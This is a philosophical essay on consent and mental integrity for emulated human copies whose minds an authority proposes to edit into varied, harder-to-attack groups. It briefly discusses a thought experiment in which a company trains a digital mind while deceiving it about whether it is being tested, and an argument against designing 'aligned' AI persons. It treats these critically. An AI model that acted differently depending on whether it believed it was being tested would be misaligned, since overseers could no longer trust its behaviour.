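A sibling copy could at most consent for a copy who cannot decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the legal standard for patients who have lost capacity. A surrogate works out what the patient would have chosen (*substituted judgment*) or, if there is too little evidence for that, considers the patient's *best interests*. A sibling who split off last week would know the patient very well, but no surrogate may overrule a patient who can decide for herself. A sibling also has a stake in the answer, since she may benefit from a safer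 clan without taking the 0.2% risk of impairment. IEET's essay would let a committee or guardian consent for a mind that cannot yet do so, but only if they put that mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success, and a sibling should meet the same standard.

A clan can vote on matters that no copy can settle alone, such as how many variants there should be and who pays for them, but it cannot consent on a member's behalf. If 600,000 copies vote for the edit and 400,000 vote against it, the authority still lacks consent from the 400,000. A vote among newly started copies is also weak evidence of wide support, because they share the same memories and reasoning and will tend to give the same answer, so their votes may amount to one person's opinion.

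### Whether earlier consent binds a later copy

Suppose Mira agrees, before anyone copies her, that the authority may edit her copies later even if they object. This would be a *Ulysses contract*, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some people with bipolar disorder make such agreements, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Mira would have a similar reason, since an attacker who has won over one of her copies will probably tell that copy to refuse repair.

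In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, a paper about dementia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) gives a well-known defence of letting people bind their later selves. He argues that we respect people's choices because they let people shape their lives by their own values. He doubts that we do so because people know their own interests best, since we let people smoke even when they themselves think they shouldn't. A woman who decides how others should treat her if she becomes demented is shaping her life by her own values, so Dworkin thinks her decision should hold even if she later wants something else. He calls this *precedent autonomy*.

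*Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells his later example of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia who spends hours happily looking at the same magazines. Years earlier, she had made it clear that she did not want anyone to prolong her life in such a state. Should her doctors withhold antibiotics if she catches an easily treatable pneumonia? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin thinks Margo still has an interest in avoiding what she saw as an indignity, although she no longer understands that interest. He compares this to preserving a dead sailor's beloved boat for the sailor's sake.

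But Dworkin limits precedent autonomy in a way that settles most of Mira's case. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one, and who then begs for one when he is dying. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled once he recovered his senses, Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. An ordinary copy of Mira who refuses an edit is like the competent man. She has changed her mind while still in charge of her life, so the earlier agreement no longer binds her.

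A Ulysses contract could still help after an attack. If the attack has deranged a copy, her earlier instruction to restore her should count for more than her protests. The case is harder if an attacker has patiently persuaded her, because she may reason well from beliefs that someone planted. Her refusal is then hardly voluntary, but an authority that accepted this argument might see manipulation behind every refusal. It could also misuse Dworkin's suggestion that a demented patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices break radically with his former values. Someone independent of the authority should therefore judge whether a copy is competent, and should not treat new values as evidence of incompetence if she lives by them coherently.

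Some of the 2,000 impaired copies would fall below Dworkin's threshold. One might be too confused to manage her affairs but still love her brother, and refuse a repair because it would erase her memories of his recent visits. Dworkin would follow the instructions she gave before the edit. Agnieszka Jaworska sets a lower threshold. She thinks a patient's present interests must still be respected as long as the patient values things, even if she needs help to act on those values. Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower still, because she thinks even the bare ability to make choices deserves protection. Both views support listening to the impaired copy. The authority is a poor judge of whether her refusal counts, because it impaired her.

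Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks advance directives can have too much power even over people with dementia. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being. Many patients adapt to a life they once dreaded, and many forget the values that led them to write the directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing the outcome, so it is paternalistic to ignore a directive for that reason.

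The reply is partly right, and Mira should be free to choose an edit even if she cannot fully imagine its effects. But Dresser's evidence suggests that she may misjudge them, dreading a harmless edit or agreeing to one she would hate. Unlike Margo, she could ask a copy who already lives with the change, though the copy's approval is weaker evidence if the edit made the copy easier to please.

Doubts about personal identity weaken earlier consent further. Dworkin admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if people do not survive severe dementia. Dresser argued in 1986 that the patient may be a new individual, for whom the person who signed the directive has no right to decide. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock agree that nobody may take over another person's affairs, but they give the earlier self something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person. A healthy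 copy of Mira is a person, so that exception does not apply to her. The authority therefore does not have to find out whether a copy who refuses is the same person as the woman who signed, because the copy has either changed her mind or never consented.

### When consent goes out of date

Even if no copy objects, the authority needs to know how long it can rely on an old agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan holds that a person's self-interested concern for her future self should weaken as the psychological links between them weaken. Her right to decide for that future self might weaken in the same way. A copy who woke this morning has little reason to disown what she agreed to last night, but one who has lived apart for twenty years might feel little connection to the agreement.

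There is no natural point between one night and twenty years at which consent lapses, but the authority does not need to find one, because it can ask again. It should ask just before any edit, and seek new consent if it changes the edit or learns that the danger is smaller than it had said.

Asking a paused copy for consent raises its own problem, because it means waking someone who can be frightened, make plans and say no. If she says no, the authority must not delete her and wake another copy from the same file to seek a different answer. If each attempt, with a slightly different pitch, had a 5% chance of producing a yes, sixty attempts would give about a 95% chance that at least one copy agreed. An attacker with a stolen file would search for a weakness in the same way. The authority should therefore record every request and treat the first answer from a saved state as final for that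 request.

*Hypothetical consent*, meaning what someone would have agreed to, is evidence of what she wants, but it does not itself give permission. Suppose the authority asked 100 copies of Mira from the same saved state and 95 agreed. The next copy would probably agree too, but if the authority relied on this estimate to edit a million copies without asking them, it would alter about 50,000 women who would have refused. Hypothetical consent can guide a surrogate when a copy is too badly hurt to answer, but it is unnecessary when a copy can answer.

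### Consent that the process itself produces

OpenMind, the company in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, might try to justify its treatment of Emma by getting her to agree to it. Bradley and Saad consider this unpromising. Emma begins as an incoherent blend of thousands of brain scans, and OpenMind shapes her values over millions of subjective years. She cannot consent before this process starts, because she only becomes able to consent through it. OpenMind also deceives her about whether she is in a test or in the real world, so her consent is not informed. Her mind changes so much that agreement at one stage does not show that she still agrees at the next.

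They also find something dubious about engineering a person's consent to treatment that would normally harm her severely and is not mainly for her benefit. At the least, engineering her consent raises the standard of evidence for it. Hospitals likewise demand much better evidence of informed consent from someone offering a kidney to a stranger than from someone who needs a routine operation.

Unlike Emma, Mira was a competent adult before anyone proposed to alter her, so she can consent to the first edit before it happens. Her consent to a second edit is harder to trust if the first has made her more agreeable. Deception is also easier to avoid with Mira. If the authority wants to test a variant with fake attacks, she could agree beforehand to unannounced tests, as many employees agree to fake phishing emails. The comparison with kidney donors applies to her directly. If attackers can beat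 each variant separately, the edit makes the clan safer but not her, so she is taking a risk for others.

Even sincere consent may not protect people who can be copied. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass", because employers would want such workers. This could happen without anyone being edited. Suppose that one applicant in a thousand would agree to any alteration her employer proposed. If the employer hired only her and ran a million copies, its whole workforce would consent to an edit that 999 out of 1,000 applicants would have refused. Her consent might be genuine, but it would not show that the terms were fair. For similar reasons, Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating people whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those people would be glad to have been created.

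### People designed to say yes

Some philosophers defend giving a person motives that make her welcome her role. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that builds artificial people to almost any specification. One button produces someone who loves to sculpt, and another someone who loves to do laundry. Petersen argues that pressing the laundry button may well be permissible. The launderer would pursue her own ends while serving ours, so we would not be using her *merely* as a means. We would not have taken any other desires from her, because she did not exist before she had these. We did not choose the desires evolution gave us either, and Petersen sees no reason why designed desires should make someone less free.

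He adds that if she reasoned her way out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her carry on. He also rules out designing people who crave dangerous tasks, and admits he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about the idea as a whole.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that designing a person for a purpose is itself wrong, because we have no right to impose a purpose on her life, even the purpose of living freely. Petersen and Pruss disagree about whether a purpose that someone else chose for a person can really be her own. Petersen points out that breeders designed Labradors to enjoy fetching, yet the dogs themselves clearly want to fetch.

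If the authority wants to edit a running copy, it need not decide between them, because Mira already has purposes. Petersen suspects that people object to the Person-o-Matic partly because they confuse it with brainwashing someone who already has contrary desires. Giving a reluctant copy the desire to cooperate would be brainwashing of this kind, so his defence would cover the edit only if it went deep enough to replace her with somebody new.

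Bradley and Saad discuss a related thought experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. *Sun Probe* is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers have given it a passion for plunging into the sun. It knows this, and joyfully regards the mission as its own free choice. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creating it would be wrong if the mission were trivial, because it would then lack self-respect. Another objection is that a being with ready-made values may get no chance to reflect on them and change them. Bradley and Saad add that Emma's case is worse, because OpenMind cannot give her suitable values from the start and has to train her to have them.

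Schwitzgebel's short story *Passion of the Sun Probe* shows how little a formal consent procedure can do about this. Mission control must not let the probe continue without its free and informed consent. It supplies the regulations, offers the probe a home on an asteroid with enough fuel to get there, and can abort the mission through an override. When the probe agrees at once to continue, mission control rejects the answer as too quick. The probe then calculates that it would have 18.2 times as much happiness on the asteroid, says it still prefers the sun, and gets approval. Meanwhile, the probe has received a message from an older probe that once chose the asteroid, and has deleted it in disgust.

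The probe passes mission control's checks for understanding, a real alternative and the freedom to withdraw. The problem is how it acquired its motives, which a test of its present state of mind cannot reveal. To find out whether Mira's consent is her own, an examiner should therefore read the history of her file as well as talk to her. If someone has edited her attitude to authority or to risk, her agreement is *engineered consent*, and the examiner should consult her views from before the edit.

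An authority that engineered consent would also undermine its own security plan. If it made all ten variants eager to accept its requests, an attacker who could forge a message from the authority could exploit that eagerness in all of them with one attack. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody can rely on self-respecting persons to conform to others' goals when these conflict with their own interests. An inspector should therefore be suspicious of a consent procedure that no copy ever refuses.

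### Consent to a secret draw

Informed consent seems to require the authority to tell Mira exactly what it will do to her. But an attacker may then trick her into revealing this and tailor an attack to it. The authority can reduce this conflict between consent and security by telling her everything except the result of a random draw.

Operating systems protect software in a similar way. *Address space layout randomization* places the parts of a program at random positions in memory when the program starts. The method is public, and only the positions on a particular machine are secret. An attack that relies on code being at a fixed position usually fails and often crashes the program, which may alert its owner. But an attacker can try every position if there are few of them, and may be able to work out others if the program leaks one.

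Patients in blinded drug trials already consent to something comparable. They know which treatments the trial compares, what each might do to them and their chance of getting it, but not which one they receive, though their doctors can find out in an emergency. Mira could likewise agree to a published range of edits, each with a stated probability, without learning which one she drew. The published description must make any bad outcomes clear. If one edit in ten would make her love her brother less, she has to be willing to accept that edit, because she might draw it.

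She could instead reject some settings and be assigned one of the rest by the draw. But copies with the same past will tend to reject the same ones. If all million copies rejected the same four settings, there would be six variants of about 167,000 copies each instead of ten of 100,000, and one attack could reach more people. The authority might respond by offering better settings. It should also keep each copy's choices private, since an attacker who knew them could narrow down which variant she has.

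Hiding the result gives Mira only limited protection. An attacker who steals her edited file may be able to read the setting directly, and with only ten settings, one guess in ten would be right. A copy may also discover the setting herself. If she stays calm through an alarm that would once have upset her, she knows roughly what the engineers did, and an attacker who talks to her for an afternoon may notice too. Hiding that setting from her would then achieve nothing. The authority should therefore tell her which trait it has changed and in which direction. It should withhold only the exact setting, and only if that setting is hard to discover and would help an attacker.

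Under such partial secrecy, she can still give the truthful account of the change that Schechtman's narrative view requires, because she lacks only the exact amount. A programme hidden from everyone would leave Mira nothing to consent to, so it would need a different defence.

Secrecy conflicts with the earlier suggestion that a clan could publish each copy's variant so that employers know what to expect, because attackers could also use the list to choose an attack for each copy. Employers could instead learn the range of settings and test a particular copy for the work they want her to do. If a setting turns out to be harmful, the copies who have it need to know at once, even if warning them reveals who they are.

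### A consent procedure for Mira

The authority could ask each of Mira's million running copies in the following way.

1. It publishes the range of edits, the probability of each, the 1% yearly risk of attack and the 0.2% risk of impairment. It says how uncertain these figures are, and whether the edit would protect the copy herself or mainly the clan. It also describes any defence that would leave her mind alone.
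2. It leaves out any edit that would make her more obedient, more easily pleased or less able to regret the change.
3. An examiner whom the authority neither pays nor appoints checks her file for earlier tampering and talks to her to confirm that she can decide. The examiner does not treat a refusal as a sign of incapacity.
4. She gets several days at her normal speed to think. She can talk to volunteers who already live with each kind of edit, and to at least one copy who refused.
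5. The authority guarantees that she will keep her hardware, her job and her share of the clan's savings if she says no. Without this guarantee, her answer is not voluntary.
6. She agrees, refuses or crosses out particular settings. The examiner records the answer, and the authority may not seek a different one by restarting an earlier state of her.
7. Just before the edit, the examiner asks whether she still agrees. A machine that the authority cannot control then draws her setting. Two independent bodies each hold half of the record, so neither can read it alone, and they combine the halves if she needs treatment.
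8. The authority asks again before any further edit. Someone may also need to approve the result afterwards, but that approval does not replace her agreement beforehand.

For a new copy started from a saved state, the authority would ask Mira for consent just before saving her. If the edit can wait, it would also ask the copy when it wakes. Some copies will refuse, so the authority should wake only as many as it is willing to keep running.

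The plan would still work if a few copies refused, because they would form one more group with a different weakness. If 10% refuse, that leaves 100,000 unaltered copies and ten variants of 90,000, so an attack on any one group can reach at most 100,000 people. Those who refuse keep their original 1% yearly risk, which they may accept for themselves. If half refuse, one attack can still reach 500,000. Copies who have only recently started are likely to answer alike, so nearly all of them may agree, or hardly any. If hardly any agree, the authority would have to offer an edit they liked better, find another defence, or argue that the danger justified altering them against their will.

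## What mental integrity and cognitive liberty protect

A copy of Mira who refuses the edit may feel that she should decide what happens inside her mind. Two claims express this feeling in terms a court could use. *Mental integrity* is her interest in not having anyone significantly interfere with her mind without her consent, and *cognitive liberty* is her freedom to make or refuse changes to it. Lawyers and philosophers developed both claims for biological humans, mostly in response to devices that stimulate the brain or record its activity, so applying them to emulated people relies on analogy.

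### Different rights under the same names

Writers define these rights differently, and an authority might pick the definition that suits its plan. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, use "mental integrity" to mean a right against certain kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind, whether or not the interference does any harm. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who proposed a list of *neurorights* in 2017, use the term more narrowly. Their definition, as Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) explain in *The Right to Personal Integrity*, covers an act only if it manipulates neural signalling directly, lacks informed consent and causes physical or psychological harm.

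If the authority edits all million copies without asking, the 2,000 impaired copies have a complaint under either definition of mental integrity, provided that a model of neural signalling counts as neural signalling. The other 998,000, who are warier but otherwise well, have a complaint only under Douglas and Forsberg's definition. Ienca and Andorno still protect them, but through cognitive liberty, which in their proposal includes the right to refuse coercive neurotechnology. The authority therefore could not rely on their definition of mental integrity alone to show that it had wronged only 2,000 people.

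Other writers define these terms differently. Andrea Lavazza defines mental integrity as mastery of one's mental states and brain data, which *On Neurorights* treats as another name for cognitive liberty. Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel (2014) argue for a right to *mental self-determination*, which includes freedom from severe interference and the freedom to determine the contents of one's own mind. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the legal scholar Nita Farahany uses cognitive liberty as the broadest term, meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including mental privacy and freedom of thought. Ienca and Andorno also list a right to "psychological continuity", which protects a person's sense of who she is over time. Parfit uses that term differently, to mean an overlapping chain of psychological connections.

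In 2004, Wrye Sententia defined cognitive liberty as the freedom to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, asks whether anyone controls that process even in the best conditions. A copy of Mira with good tools and access to her own file could have more control over it than any biological human. The authority could remove that control by locking the file.

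### Three reasons for a right over the mind

Douglas and Forsberg begin with an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile saline. The injection has no noticeable effect, but it seems worse than merely entering the bedroom, and a right to bodily integrity would explain why. They then develop three rationales for a similar legal right over the mind.

One argument for a duty not to interfere with other people's minds appeals to intuition. In one case, a barista thinks a regular customer seems sad and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In another, the customer looks wheezy and the barista secretly gives him a mild asthma drug, which helps him breathe. Both drugs interfere with his body to a similar degree, but giving him the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. Such a duty would explain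 the difference. It would also explain why it is wrong to hypnotise someone against her will, which barely affects her body. If Mira's emulation includes a simulated body, an engineer could create the same pair of cases by secretly lifting her mood or easing her breathing.

Another reason to protect the mind is consistency with how we treat the body. People often justify bodily integrity by saying that we own ourselves, or that control over our bodies protects our autonomy. Both arguments seem to cover the mind at least as well, since a hypnotised person has lost control of her life as surely as one who is tied up. Mira's employer may own the processor she runs on, and might regard an edit to her mind as a change to its own equipment. But if Mira owns herself at all, she must own her mind, because she has no biological body.

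The last rationale is that new technology weakens the case for thinking such a right unnecessary. People might think it unnecessary because nobody can alter a mind directly, because bodily rights already cover most ways of doing so, or because courts could never detect the change. In reply, Douglas and Forsberg describe a housemate who creeps in at night and holds magnets just above your scalp to reduce the pain in your leg. They argue that she has acted wrongly without touching you, and that brain imaging may eventually provide evidence of such changes. All of these replies would be stronger for an emulation. An engineer can change Mira's mind by changing a file, bodily rights give her little protection, and comparing the file with yesterday's would reveal the edit, though perhaps not what it did to her.

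Douglas and Forsberg take no position on whether the rationales succeed, and write that they are "not at all convinced" that they do. Perhaps states should stay out of people's minds only because intervening usually does more harm than good, or perhaps enforcing the right would be too burdensome. The authority could answer an objection based only on harm by making the edit safe, but if Mira has a right, even a safe edit needs her consent or a special justification.

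*An Intuitive Argument for a Moral Right Against Mental Interference* (Douglas, Forsberg and Savulescu, 2026) and *Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026) both defend such a right. *Protecting Minds* relies on intuitions about cases and on self-ownership. Neither kind of argument depends on what a mind is made of, so if these arguments work for biological humans, they should also extend to emulated persons.

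### Whether the new right adds anything

In a 2024 *Journal of Medical Ethics* symposium on the right to mental integrity, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel argue in *Neurorights in question* that some definitions are so broad that violations would be everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. They think the right encourages too much confidence in consent. They also consider it superfluous, because older ideas such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy and harm already explain what is wrong in most cases. Sean Aas's reply, *In defence of mental integrity*, uses their objections to clarify what the right would involve.

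The complaint about consent applies directly to Mira, since an authority could edit her until she agreed. The complaint that mental integrity is superfluous is harder to judge. Harm explains why it is wrong to impair 2,000 copies, but not why it is wrong to secretly make a copy happier. Bodily rights and privacy do not explain the second case either, if the engineer reads nothing and changes only a file. Autonomy probably explains it, and *A healthcare approach to mental integrity*, another paper in the symposium, observes that definitions based on control make mental integrity indistinguishable from autonomy. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* considers dropping the newer term for the same reason, but suggests that it may help identify one particular way of losing autonomy.

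The choice of word matters little for a healthy copy, but it may matter for an impaired one. A copy who is too confused to run her own life has little autonomy left to protect, yet it would still be wrong to rewrite her affections for convenience. *Mental integrity, autonomy, and fundamental interests* (2024) solves this problem by basing the right to mental integrity on simpler capacities to feel, think and will. On this view, an authority that had damaged a copy would still not be free to experiment further on her mind.

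### What the law protects now

Nobody wrote any current law on mental integrity for emulated people. The main provisions protect biological humans as follows.

| Source of law | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 3 | Everyone's physical and mental integrity | Binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | Private life, which includes physical and mental integrity | Allows lawful and proportionate interference |
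| European Convention, Article 3; International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 | Freedom from torture and from inhuman or degrading treatment | No exceptions, but covers only severe cases |
| European Convention, Article 9; International Covenant, Article 18 | Freedom of thought | No exceptions for inner thought, but lawyers dispute what counts as thought |
| International Covenant, Articles 9 and 17 | Security of the person; privacy | Article 9 requires fairly serious injury; Article 17 allows justified interference |
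| Chilean constitution, Article 19(1) | Physical and psychological integrity, with special protection for brain activity | Leaves the detailed rules to later legislation |
| UNESCO recommendation of 2025 | Freedom of thought and other rights affected by neurotechnology | Not binding |

The European Court of Human Rights reads a right to mental integrity into Article 8, but has decided few cases about it. Ligthart and colleagues note that the court has applied the right to school bullying and defamation, neither of which involves direct intervention in the brain. The effect on the person must be "sufficiently adverse", and the court has not settled whether secretly giving someone antidepressants that make her happier would qualify. Making Mira warier would raise much the same question.

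Freedom of thought offers stronger protection if it applies, because the state may not override it, though *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) asks whether the right is absolute. On the broadest reading, it covers any mental state with content, including a wish for coffee. The European court's decisions fit a narrower reading, which protects views that have "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Ligthart and colleagues doubt that feelings, risk-taking or empathy are "thoughts" in the ordinary sense. So an edit to Mira's political beliefs would probably breach the right, while one that made her more cautious would probably not. This is awkward because she might mind losing her warmth towards her brother far more than losing an opinion about taxes.

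Treatment can also be degrading without causing lasting injury. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European court condemned a judicial beating partly because it treated the victim as an object in the power of the authorities. Ligthart and colleagues think that brain stimulation of prisoners could raise the same concern if the state relied on it alone, but less so if the state combined it with education or therapy that engages with the prisoner as a person. An authority that altered a million emulated minds overnight without speaking to any of them could be criticized on the same grounds.

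Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment, published on 25 October 2021 (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity. It also instructs legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to erase brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator and one of the amendment's sponsors. The case was about recording a brain, not changing one, so it is a better precedent for a copy who wants a stolen file erased than for one resisting an edit.

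UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025). The recommendation is non-binding and calls for people to keep control over their minds and bodies (UN News, 2025). It also asks that any use of neurotechnology be proportionate to its purpose (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*).

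An editorial on the Chilean reform by Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák quotes a definition of neurotechnology that includes devices that "emulate" the neural systems of natural persons. This is the closest the law comes to covering emulation. Under that definition, Mira would be neurotechnology rather than someone the law protects from it. *Protection of the Mind under the ECHR* argues that judges can adapt the European Convention to new interventions in the brain. To protect Mira, they would first have to accept that the Convention's word "everyone" includes her.

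### Editing a mind and educating it

Suppose the authority makes one variant warier by editing its members' files, and another by sending its members on a course about forged calls. The copies might end up equally wary, but most people would object more to the edit. Bublitz and Merkel offer a possible reason. They call an intervention *indirect* if it reaches the mind through the senses and *direct* if it takes another route, such as a drug or an electric current. A copy on a course can doubt the teacher, ask for evidence or ignore the advice, whereas an edit changes her without giving her a chance to question it.

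Ienca and Andorno would limit mental integrity to direct interventions. Ligthart and colleagues disagree, because this would exclude threats and indoctrination, which work through the senses. They think directness matters when a court decides how strong a reason the state needs for an intervention, since a direct change generally leaves the person less control. Indirect methods can also do great damage. Ligthart and colleagues cite studies in which prisoners' mental abilities had declined after three or four months in prison.

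A more promising test is whether the change depends on reasons. Ratoff argues in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* that each of us has a right to form attitudes in the light of reasons. On this view, argument is the model of permissible influence, while drugs, subliminal messages and advertising that gives no reasons infringe the right. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas argues for a similar right against some changes to our mental states that come about through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against them. The clearest examples are physical interventions in the brain without consent, but he also includes some psychological interventions, such as the randomised rewards that keep people playing computer games.

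The reasons test handles some cases that the senses test gets wrong. An engineer could write into Mira's file a perfect memory of having taken the course. She would wake up knowing the warning signs and could explain why each one matters. But the same procedure could install false warning signs just as easily, and she would have no chance to question them as they went in. This would be an edit, even though its content looks like education. The engineer could also condition her through her senses by playing an unpleasant noise whenever a stranger called. The senses test would count this as indirect, but the noise gives her no reason to distrust strangers.

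Diversification is hard to reconcile with the reasons test. If the authority gives ten variants ten different levels of suspicion, at most one level can be exactly what the evidence about callers supports, and the authority chose the others because they differ. Education would have the same fault if it taught some copies that callers are usually honest and others that they are usually criminals. But the authority could teach each variant something different and true. One could learn to listen for odd pauses, another to ring back on a known number, and a third to ask about something only her brother would know. The copies would then be harder to fool with one script, and none would have to believe something for the sake of variety.

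Attendance might still be compulsory. Ligthart and colleagues favour a right that protects people against any significant mental interference. On their view, compulsory lessons can infringe this right, but the state can often justify them, as it does for children. The authority would have a weaker case for schooling adults against their will, though security training that human employees must attend raises much the same question. The authority's case would be much stronger if copies could disagree with the teacher without penalty.

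### How small a change is too small to count

Douglas and Forsberg observe that waving a hand near your arm, so that the hairs quiver, does not infringe your bodily integrity. Some effects on a mind must be equally trivial, but Douglas and Forsberg do not try to say how large an effect must be to infringe mental integrity. Bublitz would count any non-trivial change to a person's mental functioning or important mental states as an infringement, including an unwanted improvement. On this view, the authority could not defend an edit just by showing that Mira now remembers names better.

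The European Court of Human Rights treats even a minor bodily interference against someone's will as an interference with private life under Article 8, and has applied this to taking a cheek swab. It does not apply Article 8 to the duty to wear a seat belt. If courts treated minds the same way as bodies, almost any edit that Mira could notice would need a justification. Even a short-lived change can seem wrong, as when someone slips an antidepressant into another person's coffee and it wears off within hours.

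Critics fear that such a low threshold would turn every upsetting conversation into a violation. Ligthart and colleagues answer that we usually consent to conversations by taking part in them. They add that a broad right need not forbid much, because the state may limit it for good reasons. German constitutional law, for example, protects even the freedom to feed pigeons in the park, but a city may stop it for a good reason.

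An edit might fall below the threshold if the edited copy differed from an unedited one no more than two unedited copies differ from each other. But an edit that small may not stop an attacker. It could do so only if the attack relies on some fine detail of how the emulated person's mind works, such as her response to an exact pattern of pauses in a forged voice. If the attack instead uses her love for her brother, any edit that defeats it will probably be one she would care about.

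The threshold should apply to the total change, as it should for the loss of psychological links. Otherwise, the authority could make a large change through monthly edits that are each too small to count.

### A mind without a skull

Bodily rights often protect human minds indirectly, since it is hard to change someone's brain without a needle, a scalpel or a pill. Rainey relies on this when he argues that neurorights are unnecessary. He says the brain is part of the body, which existing law already protects, and that careful data protection can deal with most of the rest. His first point does not help Mira, who has no brain to protect, so she depends on mental integrity more than any human does.

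She could try to claim something else as her body. The processor is a poor candidate, since her host may move her to another one every night without affecting her. Her simulated body is a better one, because she may feel pain in it, but an engineer could rewrite her whole character without changing that body. The file is the closest equivalent to a body. If it counts as hers, even an edit without mental effects would wrong her as the saline injection wrongs the sleeper. That might go too far, because her host would then need her consent to compress the file or rearrange it in storage. Such maintenance should probably need her consent only if it exposes her to a real risk of damage.

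Data protection law suits an emulated person surprisingly well, since her mind is data. But it treats data as records about a person, and a court could let her correct a wrong address without recognising that changing the file that holds her mind is closer to surgery. It might also give her too little protection against an employer that lawfully owned the records.

It is also unclear where her mind ends. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, find that most accounts of the right rest on the unstated assumption that the mind is inside the brain. Some philosophers think the mind can extend beyond it. In their best-known example, Otto, who has dementia, looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. If the notebook is part of his mind, tearing out a page may interfere with his mental integrity. Tesink and colleagues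 do not endorse this view, but they show that it would greatly widen the right.

Counting tools as part of the mind would also blur the distinction between altering a copy's mind and changing its tools, which the authority needs. A filter that checks Mira's calls seems to protect her without altering her mind. But after some years she might rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook, and removing it could then count as an alteration. Clan members who share one set of notes might even share part of their minds. A practical rule could give the emulation itself the strongest protection and separately protect the tools a copy depends on, without deciding where the mind ends.

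### When copies want to become alike again

A mandate to keep copies different affects cognitive liberty in two ways. It forces a change on Mira, and it may also forbid her to undo the change or to take a setting that one of her siblings has. The edit takes one night, but the ban could last for the rest of her life, and it would bind even a copy who had agreed to the edit.

The authority would have a reason for such a ban. Suppose one of the ten settings is the most pleasant, and 30% of the copies in each of the other nine variants switch to it. One attack on that variant could then reach 370,000 copies instead of 100,000.

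How far cognitive liberty protects a copy who wants to change back depends on what kind of right it is. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* describes a negative side, the freedom to refuse coercive neurotechnology, and a positive side that includes equal access to neurotechnologies considered ethical. Rainey uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinctions to argue that these so-called rights are only *privileges*, which means that others have no right to stop the holder but, unlike with a claim-right, owe the holder no duty. On his account, engineers would have no duty to give Mira her old file or help her use it, so whoever held the file would have most of the power over whether she changed back. But the authority could not treat her as having wronged it just because she wanted to change back, and would need a separate ground for the ban, such as danger to others.

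She may also have a stronger complaint based on mental integrity. *Consent in flux* reports that, for Guido Cassinadri and Ienca, removing a brain implant from someone who has come to depend on it violates her mental integrity. Applied to an altered copy, their reasoning means that nobody may force her back to the original to reunite the clan if she has built her life around the edit. It also means that, if she has never accepted the edit, every day under the ban prolongs an interference she did not want.

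A ban on restoring any copy's original settings would be far harsher than a cap on the number of copies in each variant, because it would forbid a copy to return to its earlier character even if no other copy had done so. A cap leaves most copies some freedom, and the authority could reduce the burden further by letting copies exchange settings in pairs. Each variant would stay the same size, although each exchange would require two more edits, each with its own risk of impairment. The authority could also reserve 100,000 places for copies who want their original settings back.

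The authority should not forbid copies to become alike through ordinary life. If a trusting copy spends a week with a wary sibling and comes to share her view of strangers, the trusting copy has changed her mind for reasons, and Ratoff's right protects that kind of change. Article 19 of the International Covenant also protects the freedom to hold opinions, which Ligthart and colleagues take to include forming them by reasoning. To stop such convergence, the authority would have to keep the copies apart, censor their conversations or edit them again whenever they began to agree. A plan that could work only this way would require indefinite control over what copies think.

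### A clan that wants to stay identical

Mental integrity protects each copy's own mind, but it does not protect sameness between copies, which is a relation between minds. A clan that relies on its sameness for trust might resent ten variants as a family would resent being split up. But if one copy freely chooses to become calmer, her sibling loses a perfect match without anyone interfering with the sibling's mind. The clan therefore cannot use its members' mental integrity as a reason to stop her, and forcing her to stay the same would violate her cognitive liberty.

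If no member of the clan wants to change, each copy can refuse for herself. The clan then stays identical without needing a group right, because the authority has to respect a million separate refusals. A copy does not need to explain why she wants to remain as she is, even if her only reason is that her siblings are staying as they are.

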